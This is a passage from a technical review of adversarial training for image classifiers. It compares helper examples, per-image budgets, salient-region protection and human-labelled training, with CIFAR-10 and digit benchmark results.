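| Test on CIFAR-10 | Full method | Without the special targets and LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Gradient-based attack, 8/255 | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient-based attack, 16/255 | 22.7% | 24.9% |
| Attack without gradients, 16/255 | 31.2% | 32.0% |

The full method did worse against the gradient-based attack at 16/255. The lower score could reflect intended behavior, because the method allows the model to change its answer when the true class changes, and the test counts those answers as errors. The model could also have become less robust. The small drop in the last row suggests some loss of robustness, if that attack does preserve labels. People would have to label the attacked images to determine the cause.

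### Helper examples beyond the budget

Adversarial training tells a model to keep its answer up to the edge of the budget but doesn't tell it where to stop. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that the region with the original answer grows needlessly far in some of the attacked directions, at the cost of accuracy. Their helper-based training adds an extra picture and label to limit this growth. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives the formula:

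$$\tilde x = x + 2\delta, \qquad \tilde y = \arg\max f_{\text{std}}(x+\delta)$$

The attack finds a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and the helper image $\tilde x$ goes twice as far in the same direction. The helper's label is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network $f_{\text{std}}$ predicts for the attacked image. If the original label is "cat" and $f_{\text{std}}$ predicts "dog", the model is trained to predict "cat" at $\delta$ and "dog" at $2\delta$, so its boundary should fall between the two.

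Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helpers "wrongly labelled" examples, which is accurate when judged against the original label. If the doubled alteration makes the image look convincingly like a dog, the new label matches what a person would say. But an ordinary network can also classify the image as a dog because of faint patterns that people don't notice, and then the helper trains the model to make a real error. The method limits excessive invariance, but it doesn't target the point where people change their answer.

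### A budget for each image

Another way to avoid wrong labels is to stop the attack sooner on images that change class easily. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* proposes that contrast affects how easily an image changes class, and shows low-contrast images that change class at budgets too small to change the class of high-contrast ones. For example, a slight change in shading can erase the outline of a pale bird against a pale sky.

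Existing methods set the limit according to a model's behaviour. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after the model's prediction changes, instead of using the whole budget to raise the loss. In the tests at 16/255 described above, it kept 75.3% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 64.9% for ordinary adversarial training, and was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes two other approaches. MMA adapts the budget to each image's distance from the model's own boundary and trains the model to increase that distance. DAAT uses a second network, trained on unaltered images, to help set the budget.

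A model's decision boundary is a poor guide for setting the perturbation budget if the model is already too invariant. Suppose people stop seeing a cat at 6/255 but the model keeps answering "cat" until 12/255. A budget based on the model's boundary would then include pictures that people call something else. Even a budget based on human answers couldn't fit every alteration of the same photograph, as the goldfinch and pineapple examples showed.

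### Protecting the parts that matter

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, vary the budget within each image. They mark the regions that matter for the class and forbid the training attack to touch them. If $M$ is 1 for a protected pixel value and 0 elsewhere, the alteration becomes

$$\delta' = \delta\,(1-M)$$

If an attack isn't allowed to change the cat's pixels, it can't give the cat a dog's muzzle. However, it can still add a dog to the background, and the restriction also rules out changes in lighting that leave the cat recognisable.

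Redgrave and Czajka used hand-drawn outlines of the birds in a collection of photographs as one set of maps. They made the other maps with an adversarially trained network, protecting the smallest set of pixel values that accounted for half of the total size of its input gradient. They wanted to improve accuracy on unaltered images, so they didn't measure how many labels the maps kept from changing. In tests, AutoAttack could alter the whole image, including the protected pixel values.

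The table includes PART, a 2024 method with the opposite rule, which reduces the budget outside the important regions.

| Dataset and network | Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial | 74.4% | 28.4% |
| | PART | 80.0% | 34.9% |
| | Protected regions | 82.3% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Ordinary adversarial | 83.9% | 45.5% |
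| | PART | 78.5% | 33.8% |
| | Protected regions | 86.1% | 36.5% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Ordinary adversarial | 34.6% | 4.6% |
| | PART | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | Protected regions, human outlines | 52.3% | 5.0% |
| | Protected regions, network's maps | 57.2% | 1.6% |

Protecting regions consistently improves accuracy on unaltered images, but its effect on robustness at 8/255 is mixed. Robustness fell by nine points on the larger CIFAR-10 network and rose on the smaller one. That gain is relative to a weak baseline, since Dong and colleagues got 47.4% from ordinary adversarial training of a similar network. PART also did almost as well on the smaller network as the rule it contradicts, so the choice of pixels may not explain the gain. Protecting the same number of random pixels would be a useful control.

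Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people only whether pictures of birds had been altered. Over 80% of answers were right for pictures altered at 8/255. This contradicts the common description of that budget as imperceptible, at least for large photographs. It doesn't show whether people would have named a different bird.

### Joint training with human labels

Only one of these remedies, tested by Rauter and colleagues, trains the classifier on people's labels for altered pictures. In each round, they combined 1,000 newly attacked digits, which kept their original labels, with the 500 digits that people had labeled. The model learns to ignore noise from the attacked digits and to notice new strokes from the ones people labeled.

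| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3, original labels | Hand-altered digits, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD examples, then human-labelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind of attack after the other made the network lose much of its resistance to PGD. Training on both at once produced a compromise that beats the networks trained on only one kind when between 43% and 90% of the attacks it faces are invariance-based. It still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

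The results varied a lot during training. After 923 rounds the same network reached 87% and 76% on the two kinds of attack, but picking the best round by its test score makes a method look better than it is. Each attack test used only 100 digits, so the 13-point gain in agreement with people over PGD training alone is about two standard errors. Nobody knows whether 500 labels would help as much with photographs, which can change class in many more ways than digits can.

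### Results on the standard test

Most of these methods have published results on CIFAR-10 for small ResNet-18-type networks trained without extra images. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) gives the figures for helper examples. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* introduces RPAT++ and describes ReBAT as the previous best at balancing the two kinds of accuracy. The training schedules differ, so gaps of about a percentage point mean little.

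| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Friendly adversarial | 84.4% | 48.1% |
| Soft labels | 84.3% | 49.1% |
| Helper examples | 84.9% | 49.1% |
| Oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% |
| ReBAT | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| RPAT++ (2025) | 82.6% | 51.0% |

The newest method is only 0.1 points more robust than oracle-aligned training from 2022 when robustness is measured against the original labels, but it is more accurate on unaltered images.

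Much larger gains have come from bigger networks and artificial training images. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% with the TRADES loss and none of the remedies above. Its training allows for doubt about a label only through label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the probability from the given label and spreads it evenly over all ten classes. A horse that the attack has turned into a dog therefore gets a target of 91% "horse" and 1% "dog", the same as for "truck".
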